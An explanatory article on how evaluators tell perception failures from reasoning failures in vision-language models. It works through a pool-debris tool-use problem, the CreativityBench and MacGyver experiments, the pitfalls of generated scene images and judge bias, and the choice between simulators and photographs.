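# Telling failures of perception from failures of reasoning in vision-language models

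## What it means to fail at seeing or at reasoning

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. When it gives a wrong answer about a physical scene, it may have missed something in the picture, or it may have detected it but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Researchers call the first a failure of perception and the second a failure of reasoning. The wrong answer often looks the same either way, so researchers need experiments to tell the two apart, and they must decide where perception ends before they can design those experiments.

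### Where perception stops

*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the usual three-part design of a vision-language model. A visual encoder cuts the image into small squares called patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A projector converts these vectors into the same form as the tokens (words and pieces of words) that the language model works with. The language model then takes the image and text tokens as one sequence and produces its answer one token at a time.

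According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, and the model then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a token that covers a hairline crack in a tool handle also covers a good deal of the undamaged handle around it.

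The architecture of a vision-language model doesn't supply a boundary between seeing and reasoning. In models with a separate vision encoder, the language model has to extract facts such as "the handle is cracked" from the encoder's vectors, and this step could reasonably be called either seeing or reasoning. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) tries to sort a model's internal components into perception and reasoning by their depth in the network, and describes a middle stretch of layers where the two are hard to separate. Other models have no separate encoder. In the "native" designs that *From Pixels to Words* (2026) describes, a single network processes both image patches and words from the start. Evaluators therefore have to draw the boundary themselves, and they draw it in different places.

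*MMBench* (2023), a multiple-choice test for these models, classes an object's shape and texture under perception, but its physical properties and function under reasoning. In *Perceptual Taxonomy*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) count physical properties such as rigidity and fragility as things a model perceives, and treat using those properties for a goal as reasoning. A model that mistakes a foam tube for a stiff rod therefore fails at reasoning under *MMBench*'s scheme and at perception under *Perceptual Taxonomy*'s. Neither scheme is mistaken. Rigidity isn't visible the way colour is, and Lee and colleagues note that colour and shape alone aren't enough to identify it; one also has to know how foam behaves.

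Another way to draw the line is to count as perception everything that a complete written description of the picture would contain. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this for puzzles in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*. For a picture of a Sudoku, the description is the grid with its digits, and everything after that is reasoning. They concede that such a description is hard to define for real-world tasks. For example, a foam tube in two pieces could be described as "two short foam tubes", "a broken foam tube", or "a foam tube too short to reach anything". The last description already includes some reasoning.

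### Debris at the bottom of a pool

*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can put ordinary objects to unusual uses. One of its problems illustrates the difficulty. Debris lies at the bottom of a deep pool, and there is no long net. The task is to get the debris out using what is available, which is long tongs, a short skimmer, goggles that leak, and a pool noodle (the foam tube that swimmers float on) that has broken in half.

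The example comes from a preliminary study that took its tasks from *MacGyver*, a dataset by Tian, Ravichander and colleagues (2023). Its problems challenge functional fixedness, the human habit of thinking of an object only in its usual role. Tian and colleagues made each problem harder in two rounds, first by adding properties that rule out an easy solution and then by adding objects that probably don't help. A break in the noodle is the kind of property they added in the first round.

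The problem doesn't give the pool's depth or the tools' lengths, so it needs a few assumptions to have one definite answer. Suppose that neither the skimmer nor the tongs can reach the bottom alone, but that the skimmer can when the tongs grip the end of its handle. Suppose also that a whole noodle pushed over the handle would have extended it far enough, but that half a noodle does not.

Being broken is an attribute of the noodle. An attribute is a physical property or state of an object or one of its parts, such as being rigid, hollow, hot or cracked. Qian and colleagues separate properties that stay fixed, such as material and shape, from states that can change, such as moisture and temperature. An affordance is a use that an object's attributes make possible. For instance, a key can cut the tape on a box because its edge is thin and rigid. Affordances have conditions, and *CreativityBench*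 records three kinds: what one must first do to the object, what the surroundings must provide, and what the thing acted upon must be like. The tongs can grip the skimmer, for example, only if its handle fits between their jaws.

The problem also constrains the solution. A visible constraint is one that a picture of the scene can show, such as the noodle lying in two pieces. A non-visible constraint is one that a picture cannot show reliably, so it has to be stated in words. The standard example is temperature. Sorting the facts of the pool problem this way takes some care, since a leak in a pair of goggles may or may not show.

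### From looking to answering

To solve the problem from a picture, a model has to look at the right objects, including the noodle and the tongs. It has to read the relevant attribute, that the noodle is in two pieces, and know that each piece therefore has only half the reach. It then has to combine this with the goal and the constraints. The debris is deep down, so half a noodle is too short and something else must lengthen the skimmer. Finally, the model has to commit to the answer its own work supports. Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*, build part of this sequence into their test. The model starts with a view of the whole scene and can ask for a closer view of an object, and then of a part, before it answers.

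A failure at any of the five steps can produce the wrong answer "Push the noodle over the skimmer's handle and use it as an extension."

| Step | How the model ends up with the noodle |
| --- | --- |
| Look at the right object | It overlooks the tongs and makes do with what is left |
| Read the attribute | It examines the noodle but takes two halves lying end to end for one piece |
| Know what the attribute implies | It registers the break, but not that half a noodle has half the reach |
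| Combine with goal and constraints | It knows the piece is short, and never compares that with the depth of the pool |
| Commit to an answer | It works out that the noodle is too short and names it anyway |

A well-known example is similar to the last row. A model shown a blue banana may answer that the banana is yellow. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) separates two explanations. Either the encoder never captured the blue, or the blue reached the language model but the answer still followed the usual colour of bananas. If the second explanation is right, it would be wrong to say that the model couldn't see the colour and a stretch to say that it reasoned badly about it, because the information was there but had no effect on the answer.

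An error can also belong in more than one row. A model can misread the noodle as whole and also not know how deep a deep pool is. Correcting either fault alone might then leave the answer wrong. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) sort errors by asking the model a series of test questions. They warn that the resulting labels record how the model behaved under those tests. The labels do not show that every error has one identifiable cause.

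A more basic objection to the whole sequence is that looking and reasoning don't happen one after the other. A person at the poolside checks the ends of the noodle because they need to know how far it reaches. *Position: Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision* (2025) argues that when a model encodes the image once and then does all its reasoning in text, spatial detail that is hard to put into words is lost before the reasoning starts. This seems right for many tasks, so the five steps are useful for sorting errors but don't show the order in which a model computes things.

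### What an accuracy score leaves open

A model can also reach the right answer in several ways. Four tools allow few combinations, so a guess has a fair chance of being right. If the text lists the tools, it describes the tongs as "long", which is a strong hint in a problem about reach, even without the picture. Or the model may rely on what such objects are usually like. If it treats every foam tube as too floppy to serve as a pole, it will reject the noodle whether or not it is broken, and choose the tongs without having detected the break that was meant to test its perception.

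Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* that a high benchmark score mixes cases in which the model used the image with cases in which it could have answered from the question and its background knowledge. A low score on hard questions, they add, is equally consistent with weak perception and weak reasoning. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2025) identify arithmetic errors as a third source of wrong answers on visual puzzles, and point out that a model can also make perception errors and still answer correctly.

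A little algebra shows how much is missing. Let *s* be the share of tasks in which the model reads the decisive attribute correctly. Let *r* be the share of those tasks in which it goes on to answer correctly, and *g* the share of the misread tasks in which it answers correctly anyway, by luck or by habit. Then

accuracy = *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *g*

An ordinary benchmark measures the left-hand side and nothing else, which leaves three unknowns and one equation. Here are three invented models that all score 60%:

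| Model | *s* | *r* | *g* | Accuracy | If it read every attribute correctly | If it always reasoned correctly from a correct reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | (no misread tasks) | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 60% | 80% | 70% |

The formula is crude, since it treats reading an attribute as all or nothing and combines the last three steps in *r*. But it shows that a developer who knows only the 60% score can't tell whether spending money on better vision would bring the model to a perfect score or do nothing. Model C is perhaps the most awkward of the three, because a third of its correct answers come from tasks in which it misread the scene. It would lose those answers first if someone changed the scenes so that the usual assumptions no longer held.

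### Why the difference matters

Different failures need different remedies. If the photograph is blurred, Vo and colleagues would repair it or ask the user for a clearer one. If the model recognises the object but lacks a fact about it, they would supply the fact as text. A sharper picture of the noodle won't help a model that already detects the break but draws no conclusion from it. More time to think probably won't correct a misreading, because the extra reasoning starts from the wrong premise. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make that argument in *From Seeing to Thinking* to support training perception as a separate stage, on questions about fine visual detail, before training the model to reason about pictures.

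When a model directs a robot, the two failures also call for different precautions. Suppose a robot has to lift a pot by a cracked handle. If the model missed the crack, a second camera angle or a closer look might have caught it. If the model reported the crack but told the robot to lift anyway, extra cameras would not have helped, and the plan needed to be checked before the arm moved. The missed crack is harder for a human supervisor to catch from the written plan, because a plan based on a misreading can still be coherent. The supervisor has to compare the plan with the scene. In *CreativityBench*, Qian and colleagues warn that an improvised action with no basis in the objects' real properties may damage tools or irreversibly alter the surroundings. In such cases, testing for the cause beforehand is much better than finding it afterwards.

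Evaluators test whether a model failed at seeing or at reasoning by controlling what it must get from the picture. They can divide the facts of a task between an accompanying text and a scene image, which an image generator makes to show the starting situation. They can replace the picture with a text restatement, which describes what the picture would have shown, or remove it entirely, which gives a no-image baseline. In an own-description test, the model first describes the picture and then must answer from that description alone. A matched pair is two inputs that differ in one attribute, such as whether a noodle is whole or broken, chosen so that the right answer differs too. An attribute question asks about the attribute separately from the task, for example whether the noodle is in one piece.

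## Dividing a task between a picture and a text

Evaluators can measure how much having to look hurts a model's performance by giving it the same problem twice, once entirely in words and once with some of the facts in a picture. Qian and colleagues describe such an experiment in an appendix to *CreativityBench* (May 2026). They also vary the prompt, so each problem has four versions.

### Four versions of one problem

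The problems are 100 tool-use tasks from MacGyver, the dataset that the pool example comes from. *Thinking Out-of-the-Box*, which also presents the dataset, reports that it has 1,600 automatically generated problems. Because MacGyver is a text dataset, its constraints are written as adjectives and short phrases ("leaky", "broken in half"), and some of them are hard to draw.

In the text-only version, the text gives the goal, the available tools and all the constraints. In the image version, an image of the scene shows the tools and the visible constraints, and the text gives only the goal and the constraints that the image doesn't show.

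The direct prompt consists of a few rules (use only the available tools, respect the constraints, leave out needless steps) and a request for a plan. The guided prompt adds a fixed procedure. The model must first state the goal and what counts as success, then list every tool. For each relevant tool, it must name the important parts, infer their physical properties and work out what those properties make possible. It must then write a plan and check each step against the constraints. For the pool noodle, the model might write that the part is a hollow foam tube, that it could slide over a handle, and that at half length it won't reach far enough.

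All four versions go to the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the design works with any model.

### Which facts a picture can carry

Dividing a task between a picture and a text requires deciding which constraints to remove from the text. For the four-version experiment, Qian and colleagues say little about how to make that decision beyond the principle that visible constraints go into the picture.

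*CreativityBench* has a more detailed rule elsewhere, for annotating its household objects. GPT-5.2 had to label each attribute that enables a use as "visual" or "text" and give a reason. An attribute is visual if an image can show it clearly and unambiguously. Temperature, texture and hidden features belong in text. In one worked example, the glass of a lens is visual because glass is transparent and reflective, while the smoothness of its surface is text because one has to touch it. I am wary of both labels if the rule is meant to be strict, because clear plastic is also transparent and reflective, and highlights often show that a surface is smooth. Mistaking plastic for glass could matter, because glass breaks with sharp edges and a tough clear plastic such as polycarbonate generally doesn't.

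Here is the pool problem divided in this way:

| Fact | Where it goes in the image version | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The debris has to come out | Text | None, since this is the goal |
| Tongs, a skimmer, goggles and a noodle are at hand | Picture | The model has to recognise all four |
| There is no long net | Picture, by omission | A net could be lying just out of view |
| The noodle is in two halves | Picture | The halves must lie visibly apart |
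| The tongs are long and the skimmer is short | Picture | Lengths are comparable only if the tools lie close together |
| The goggles leak | Text, most likely | The text has to name the goggles |
| The pool is deep | Either | See below |

A picture of dry goggles may not show that they leak. An image generator could draw them half full of water, but a viewer might think someone had just rinsed them. The leak therefore probably has to be described in the text, which then reveals one of the four tools the model was supposed to find in the picture.

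The pool's depth is harder to show. A view from the poolside doesn't show how many metres of water there are, and even from directly above, refraction makes a pool look about a quarter shallower than it is. A depth marking on the tiles would help, but the image prompt that Qian and colleagues used in a related experiment rules out text overlays and labels. Leaving the word "deep" in the text would give the model a hint that reach is the problem. The model would also have to compare a depth described in the text with tool lengths shown in a picture without a scale, whereas the text-only version describes both with adjectives.

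Once the picture exists, evaluators can also check what it shows and then decide what to put in text. Qian and colleagues do this for MM-CreativityBench, the picture-based benchmark in *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*. GPT-5.4 receives images of an object and one of its parts, along with an annotated attribute, and judges whether the images are enough to support the attribute. If they aren't, a short written note about the attribute accompanies the image. The procedure covers every candidate object, so a note doesn't single out the right answer. In the pool problem, the other tools would also have notes wherever their attributes were unclear.

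This procedure is better than sorting in advance because it catches pictures that happen to be unclear. But GPT-5.4 is also a vision-language model, and if it can't detect a hairline crack, the crack goes into the text even when a person could see it. The test then loses some of its hardest perception questions. There may also be errors in the opposite direction, because GPT-5.4 is told which attribute to look for and the model under test is not.

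### What four scores would reveal

With a score for each version, one can calculate three quantities. The main effect of input is the average image score minus the average text score. The main effect of prompt is the average guided score minus the average direct score. The interaction is the gain from guidance in the image version minus the gain from guidance in the text version:

interaction = (image guided − image direct) − (text guided − text direct)

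The scores below are invented, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Invented model | Text, direct | Text, guided | Image, direct | Image, guided | Effect of input | Effect of prompt | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 4.0 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | −0.9 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| E | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 | 0 |
| F | 4.0 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.9 | −1.2 | +0.1 | 0 |

Model E does about equally well with and without the picture, and guidance helps it in both cases. It seems to have trouble organising the solution. Model F does much worse with the picture than without it, and guidance barely helps. It may be unable to get the facts from the image, however careful its procedure.

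Guidance makes little difference to Model D when the facts are in writing, but it recovers more than half of the loss when they are in a picture. The average prompt effect of +0.4 describes neither case. A plausible explanation is that D can read the attributes in a picture but doesn't look for them unless told to. In the text version, listing the tools and their properties mostly means copying them out, while the image version requires inspecting the scene. The effect of the guided prompt therefore doesn't measure reasoning alone.

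The effect of input needs similar care, because a picture can add information as well as hide it. Qian and colleagues list "richer grounding signals" as one possible source of improvement. A picture of the pool might show that the skimmer's handle fits between the jaws of the tongs, a detail missing from the text. If a model gained as much from this detail as it lost by overlooking the break in the noodle, its scores would look like E's.

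Physical facts can also be hard to take in from text. In a separate study, Qian and colleagues gave ten people with scientific or technical backgrounds 100 tasks from *CreativityBench*, which consist of long written descriptions of objects and parts. The participants picked the intended object and part only 14.6% of the time, less often than the best model. Qian and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of keeping so many written details in mind. MacGyver's problems are much shorter, so this difficulty should be smaller there, but a text score still partly reflects how hard the text is to take in.

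### The scores that exist

For the text-only version, GPT-5.2 rated GPT-4.1-mini's plans from 1 to 5 on several criteria. Under the guided prompt, feasibility (whether a person could carry out the plan under the stated constraints) rose from 3.44 to 3.52, and physical grounding (whether the plan uses the objects' properties correctly) rose from 3.44 to 3.54. Tool usage, which penalises invented tools, rose from 4.22 to 4.31, but creativity got worse.

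These changes are small. Over 100 problems, a gain of 0.08 is equivalent to eight plans improving by one point each, which could easily be chance. A larger test also found small changes. Qian and colleagues gave eight models a similar structured procedure on about 1,400 of *CreativityBench*'s own tasks, where a program can check the chosen object and part against a fixed answer. The share of correct choices changed by between −1.2 and +3.9 percentage points. This kind of guidance doesn't help these models much when the facts are already in writing.

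There are no published scores for the complete four-way comparison. The appendix to *CreativityBench* describes the four conditions but gives no scores for the full set, and neither does the project page by Qian and colleagues.

The closest substitute is a preliminary experiment in *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*. Qian and colleagues again took 100 problems from MacGyver, without saying whether they were the same 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated a scene image for each problem, and the text kept only what a picture could not represent. GPT-4.1-mini then answered under the direct and guided prompts, and GPT-5.2 judged the answers. The guided prompt modestly improved constraint coverage, tool usage and creativity. It hardly improved correctness, and the results for feasibility and physical grounding were limited or inconsistent.

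The image experiment has no scores to set against the text scores, so subtraction can't show how much worse the plans are when the model has to read a picture. The judge instead compared the two plans for each problem and declared a win, a loss or a tie on each criterion. Its instructions refer to a score for each plan, but its output contains only the verdict and a short rationale. These verdicts show which prompt did better with a picture, but not how good either plan was. They could be the same whether all the plans made from pictures were terrible or all were excellent, as long as the guided ones were slightly better.

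Pairwise verdicts could still help measure the interaction between guidance and input. The appendix to *CreativityBench* includes the same kind of judging prompt for text-only plans, so one could compare how often guided plans win with and without a picture. That comparison would not give the main effect of input, which would be the most useful number for separating perception from reasoning.

Creativity apparently fell in the text version and rose in the image version. This might be a real interaction, or it might come from the change in scoring or the use of different problems. I don't see how to tell which from the published results.

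 The rest of the pattern is similar in both experiments, with small gains from guidance and no reliable improvement in the solutions.

Qian and colleagues explain these similar results differently. For the text-only plans, they suggest that the model has a limited grasp of what objects can be used for and how to combine them. For the plans made from pictures, they conclude that listing parts and attributes doesn't ensure that a solution is based on fine-grained visual evidence. That may be true, but poor use of visual evidence can't explain the text-only result, because there was no picture. A weakness in physical knowledge could explain both results, so the image experiment alone gives little reason to blame perception.

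### What else leaves the text

Even if someone ran all four versions and found a large drop with pictures, the drop could have several causes, because the image version removes both the list of tools and their attributes. A model that mistakes the skimmer for a broom fails before it has to estimate the handle's length. The score would therefore combine errors in recognising objects with errors in reading their attributes.

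A third kind of input, the picture with a bare list of names (tongs, skimmer, goggles, pool noodle), would separate these. The difference in performance between the picture alone and the picture with names would show roughly how much is lost in recognizing the objects. The remaining difference from the full text would be closer to the loss from reading their attributes. MM-CreativityBench does something similar in its main test, which gives models the names of objects and parts along with the images. Names aren't entirely neutral, since "pool noodle" brings to mind a whole one, but they remove a large source of confusion.

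Even with names, the full text has another advantage, because its writer has already chosen which attributes to mention. The pool problem describes the noodle as broken but omits its colour, so a reader can guess that the break matters. In the picture, the break is one visible detail among others, including the noodle's colour, the tiles and the reflections on the water.

A picture can also add tools. A realistic poolside might include a garden hose or a parasol pole. The prompt for the preliminary scene images calls for the relevant objects but doesn't rule out others, and the model may use anything in the image. A plan to fish the debris out with the parasol pole could be sensible in the scene as drawn, even though the original problem has no such pole.

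### Whether the judge saw the scene

How fairly the judge can assess that plan depends on what it is given. The judging prompt in the image experiment has fields for the problem, a reference solution and the two plans, but not for the picture. Qian and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as a multimodal judge, so they could have attached the image separately, but they don't report doing so.

If the judge worked from text alone, its verdicts on tool usage are hard to interpret. With the shortened problem, it could check the plans only against the tools in the reference solution. With the original problem, it would have the full list of tools but would judge the scene MacGyver describes, which may differ from the one the generator drew. Tool usage is one of the criteria on which guidance seemed to help.

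The format of the comparison could also bias the judge. The direct plan always comes first and the guided plan second, and each is labelled with the prompt that produced it. A judge that slightly favours the second answer, or plans labelled as chain-of-thought, would show modest gains from guidance even if there were none. Removing the labels and judging each pair in both orders would correct most of this bias with little extra work.

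*Creation-MMBench* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuller arrangement to test creative tasks based on images. It has 765 cases covering 51 kinds of task, and its criteria include factual consistency with the image. It combines individual scores with pairwise comparisons and has a text-only variant. The tool-use experiment would need individual scores to compare results across inputs, and the judge would have to apply the same standard to both.

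### When a constraint disappears

The most serious problem is that the model may never have received some of the constraints. In the preliminary experiment, the image generator received the full MacGyver problem and an instruction to show the initial situation and its constraints. Every constraint that a picture could represent was then removed from the task description. Qian and colleagues describe image checks for the main benchmark, but they describe no check at this stage that each picture showed the removed constraints.

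If the generator drew the pool noodle in one piece, the break would now be in neither the picture nor the text. A model that read the picture correctly would see an intact noodle and might reasonably push it over the skimmer's handle. The judge could mark this wrong because the reference solution is for a broken noodle. A tool missing from the picture would cause a similar error. Both prompts ask the model whether the problem is solvable, so a model that correctly answered "no" for the scene shown would contradict the reference.

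The resulting scores would look just like a failure of perception. If 20 of the 100 pictures had lost a decisive constraint in this way, and the judge marked every answer to them wrong, a model with perfect perception and reasoning would get 100% on the text version and 80% on the image version.

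## Generating scene images and checking what they show

An evaluator who moves a fact from the text into a picture needs to know that the picture shows it. Qian and colleagues used an image generator for every picture in MM-CreativityBench, although photographs seem the safest choice, since a photograph of a broken pool noodle will show the break.

### Why evaluators generate pictures

Evaluators use generated images mainly because they can control what appears in them. In real pictures, the objects present, their size, the lighting and the view of each part all vary. A model might fail because a towel covered the decisive object, and that failure would be little evidence of how well it understands tools. With a generator, the evaluator can choose the objects, keep the decisive part in view and work from a list of the attributes each part should have.

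"We do not claim that generated images replace real-world embodied evaluation," Qian and colleagues write. They present the images as a controlled intermediate step for testing whether a model can use visual evidence when that evidence is available.

Generating the pictures also takes less work than photographing them. The 333 test tasks involve 974 objects with 6,344 parts, so one picture for each object, part and scene comes to 7,651 pictures. Photographing them would mean finding all those objects and arranging 333 scenes.

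However, the evaluator controls the picture only indirectly, through the prompt. They know in advance which attributes they asked for, but the picture may not have them.

### From an object part to a scene

Qian and colleagues build each task backwards from its answer. They start with an object, one of its parts, and a use that the part's recorded attributes support, such as a shower curtain rod whose rubber end pads can cushion a surface. GPT-5.4 uses this information to write an everyday problem that requires the use but doesn't mention the object or the part. For the curtain rod, the problem is a metal towel hook that keeps pressing into a painted bathroom wall.

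The next step is to add distractors, objects that should not solve the problem. Some have a part with a similar use but lack a required attribute or are in the wrong state. Others belong in the same room. Human annotators then check that the intended part works, that no distractor works equally well, and that the wording doesn't give away the answer. They also check that the objects could plausibly be in one place and that a picture could show the decisive attributes. They reword or discard tasks that fail.

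The towel hook task passed, although one of its distractors is a microfibre hand towel, which would probably also protect the paint if folded behind the hook. Qian and colleagues argue that a towel may bunch up or slip while a rubber pad stays in place. Their argument is reasonable, but a model that chooses the towel may have read the picture correctly and made a different practical judgement.

Once a task is ready, Gemini-3.1-Image-Pro draws each whole object on a white background. It then draws a close-up of each part, using the picture of the object as a reference so that the colours and shapes match. Finally, it combines the objects into one scene, using the earlier pictures as references.

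The prompt for the scene forbids labels and arrows, because a label would let a model identify an object by reading. It also forbids showing the solution, such as a rubber pad already wedged behind the hook. The scene should have few extra objects. But in pictures of single objects, the generator has to write each part's name beside it. This makes sense because the test isn't about vocabulary, but it lets a model find the end pads by reading, so locating a part doesn't test vision alone.

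Qian and colleagues check that every candidate object is present and recognisable in the finished scene, that the close-ups match the whole objects, and that the decisive part can be inspected. They regenerate or discard pictures that fail. They don't report how many failed, or whether the people checking knew what each picture was supposed to show.

The failure rate matters because each task depends on many pictures. The intended part must appear with its decisive attribute, and each distractor must appear without any attribute that would make it work. Suppose, for illustration, that a task has seven candidate objects and the generator gets the decisive attribute of each one right 97% of the time, independently. The chance that all seven are right is 0.97⁷, or about 81%, so almost one task in five would contain a picture that contradicts the answer key. Even a good generator's pictures therefore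 need checking object by object.

### When a picture needs words

The written notes described earlier come from a further check. GPT-5.4 receives the pictures of an object and one of its parts, and labels each recorded attribute VisualEnough if it can reasonably be inferred from the pictures, or TextNeeded if it is compatible with them but may be unclear. The model under test then gets a short written description of each TextNeeded attribute.

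Some of these notes contain most of what a model needs to solve the task. The note for the end pads describes them as soft, stretchable, slightly tacky rubber, and that description provides much of the solution to the towel hook problem. In another task, the intended tool for trimming wrapping paper is a storage bin lid, and the note mentions a plastic stiffener inside the lid that no ordinary picture could show. Other notes contain almost no information. The one for a beard trimmer's comb includes "specific plastic type" and "durability/sturdiness" without naming the plastic or saying how sturdy it is.

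The model can also get information from the names given with the images. The pads are labeled "non_slip_end_pads", so the model can read that they are non-slip before it sees a close-up.

Much of the "visual" evidence in this benchmark therefore reaches the model as words. If a model fails after reading that the pads are soft rubber, its perception of softness isn't to blame. Evaluators could separate such cases by comparing tasks whose decisive attribute is labeled VisualEnough with tasks whose decisive attribute is labeled TextNeeded. Qian and colleagues don't report that comparison, or how often GPT-5.4 used each label.

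There is also no label for an attribute that the picture contradicts. If the record describes a noodle as broken but the generator has drawn it whole, VisualEnough is false, and TextNeeded doesn't fit either because the attribute is incompatible with the picture. If GPT-5.4 chose TextNeeded anyway, the model under test would be shown a whole noodle and told that it is broken. Qian and colleagues do give a rule for conflicts over whether a part is visible, free or blocked, which is that the model should follow the text even if the picture looks clearer. This keeps the answer key valid, but it also means that a model does best on these points by ignoring the picture.

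GPT-5.4 is also one of the models tested, and it might have an advantage because it never has to rely on a picture alone for an attribute it judged unclear. Even so, it chose the intended object and part in 19.2% of tasks, against 24.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Still, a human check of the visibility labels would have taken little work. Qian and colleagues labelled 50 cases by hand for a different purpose, sorting the models' errors, and found that GPT-5.4 agreed with them on 92%.

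### How a generated picture misleads

The pool problem can illustrate the main ways in which a generated picture fails as a control:

| Fault | What the picture shows | Likely effect on the image score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute missing | The skimmer hides the middle of the noodle, where the break is | Lower |
| Attribute ambiguous | The two halves lie end to end with a faint line between them | Lower |
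| Attribute contradicted | The noodle is in one piece | Lower |
| Extra object | A long net hangs on the fence | Lower, if the judge rejects plans that use the net |
| Emphasis | The tongs lie alone in the foreground, brightly lit and pointing at the debris | Higher |

The faults can cancel out because some raise the score and others lower it. If some images hide the evidence and others point to the answer, the average score could look normal.

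Emphasis on the right object is the hardest fault to notice, because nothing in the picture is false. Qian and colleagues address the worry that their images give answers away by noting that the scene may not show the task being carried out, and that the model still has to search and compare. The right object could still be placed more prominently or lit better than the others. A test for this would be to show people the scene without the task and ask which object seems most important. With seven objects and no emphasis, they should pick the intended one about a seventh of the time, unless it is naturally eye-catching. Later experiments that change the picture can also expose such shortcuts.

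### Drawing what should be absent

An image generator could well draw a net on the fence, because the pool problem contains the words "no long net" and generators often draw what a prompt says is absent. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this in eight generators in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*. They wrote 200 prompts from templates, such as one for a bathroom with no horse, and collected others from real users. Another set of user prompts mentioned something that should be out of sight, such as the contents of a closed box. Claude Opus 5 judged the images, and on a held-out sample of the template images, its verdicts on whether the generator had made this error matched all the human labels.

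| Generator | Draws the absent thing (template prompts) | Draws the absent thing (user prompts) | Wrongly shows the hidden thing (user prompts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2% | 28% | 82% |
| Ideogram v3 | 8% | 55% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 12% | 38% | 77% |
| Five open-weight generators | 34–64% | 67–72% | 73–87% |

There are only 62 user prompts for absent things and 68 for hidden ones, so the percentages are rough. But GPT-Image's jump from 2% to 28% suggests that success on template sentences is weak evidence of success on ordinary descriptions. The figures for hidden things may also help explain why MM-CreativityBench needs its rule about trusting the text on whether a part is blocked.

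In the preliminary experiment with MacGyver, the image prompt included the whole problem, even any mention of missing tools, so the generator could draw tools the user didn't have. The main benchmark has the same weakness. The generator receives the task description, which for the wrapping-paper task mentions that the user has no ruler or cutting mat. If it draws a ruler, the scene contains a better tool than the lid of the storage bin. This matters less than in the MacGyver experiment, because the model being tested has to choose from a list of named objects that doesn't include the ruler.

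Huang and colleagues found that leaving the unwanted object out of the prompt worked. When Ideogram's rewriting tool revised the template prompts, usually removing any mention of the object, the open-weight generators drew it in at most 11% of images. Stating the absence more explicitly can make the object more likely to appear. Qwen's own rewriting tool tended to do that, and it raised the rate for Qwen-Image from 64% to 81%. For the pool, the image prompt should list the four tools and never mention a net.

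Automatic filters may not catch images that wrongly include an object. CLIPScore, a common measure of how well an image matches a text, averaged 0.72 for template images that wrongly included the object and 0.66 for those that correctly left it out. An evaluator who kept the images with the highest scores would tend to keep the wrong ones.

### Scenes built in a simulator

A simulator avoids much of this trouble, because a program places each object and records its state. For *PAC Bench*, Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake (2025) used the physics engine MuJoCo to test whether models recognise what prevents a robot from acting. Their scenes cover four types of constraint: an object is the wrong size or shape to rest on another, a block is holding up a second block, a stack is unstable, or an object is out of reach. They made ten scenes of each type by varying the positions and the surrounding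 objects, and rendered each scene from three viewpoints. That gives 120 pictures but only 40 arrangements, so three correct answers about one unstable stack are weaker evidence than correct answers about three different stacks.

The designer of a simulated scene knows the properties they set, but these may not be visible in the image. Doubling the weight of a block, for example, can leave every pixel unchanged. But software can also work out much of what is visible in the image. Perrault, Takiar and colleagues (2026) did this in *RealityBench* for pictures of rooftop solar installation and vehicle repair, rendered with the 3D program Blender. Their software checks whether the target is in the frame, whether anything blocks it and how many pixels it covers. They still had to withdraw 29 pictures because of a faulty texture on a sign.

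Using a simulator limits the variety of scenes. *RealityBench* has only eleven environments, and a simulated version of MM-CreativityBench would need 3D models of 974 objects with the right materials and wear. For tasks about position, reach and support, a simulator seems clearly better than an image generator. For tasks that depend on rust, damp or frayed rope, the choice depends on how much modelling the evaluator can do.

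Photographs have the opposite problem, since someone must decide afterwards what they show. Gundawar and colleagues had two people label each property of the objects in their photographs, including weight, density and stickiness. Where the two disagreed, a senior annotator decided or the team discarded the label. Two people can agree that a closed box looks light when it is full of books, so these labels record what a careful viewer would infer rather than measured values. That may well be the fairer standard for a test of perception.

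### Whether scores carry over to photographs

Recent measurements conflict on whether generated pictures are harder or easier for models than photographs, so evaluators can't simply correct for the difference. In *4DCodeBench* (2026), where AI agents reconstruct moving scenes as computer code, most models did worse on 100 real scenes than on 100 synthetic ones, but the size of the drop varied. On one measure, Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 0.88 to 0.78 and GPT-6 Astra from 0.90 to 0.85.

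By contrast, synthetic images were generally harder for models in *What's in Common?* (2025), which asks what several scenes share. This may be because the images included odd combinations, such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control. In *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026), models agreed less with people about synthetic street scenes than about photographs, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

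These comparisons use different scenes for the two kinds of picture, so some of the difference may come from what the pictures show. *BYO-Eval* (2025) controls for this better by keeping the arrangement the same. It rendered chess scenes, rebuilt 80 of them with real pieces and asked models to count the pieces in both versions. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) keeps the questions fixed and changes the style of the pictures. Redrawing 45 cartoon-like items more realistically lowered the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by at most 2.2%.

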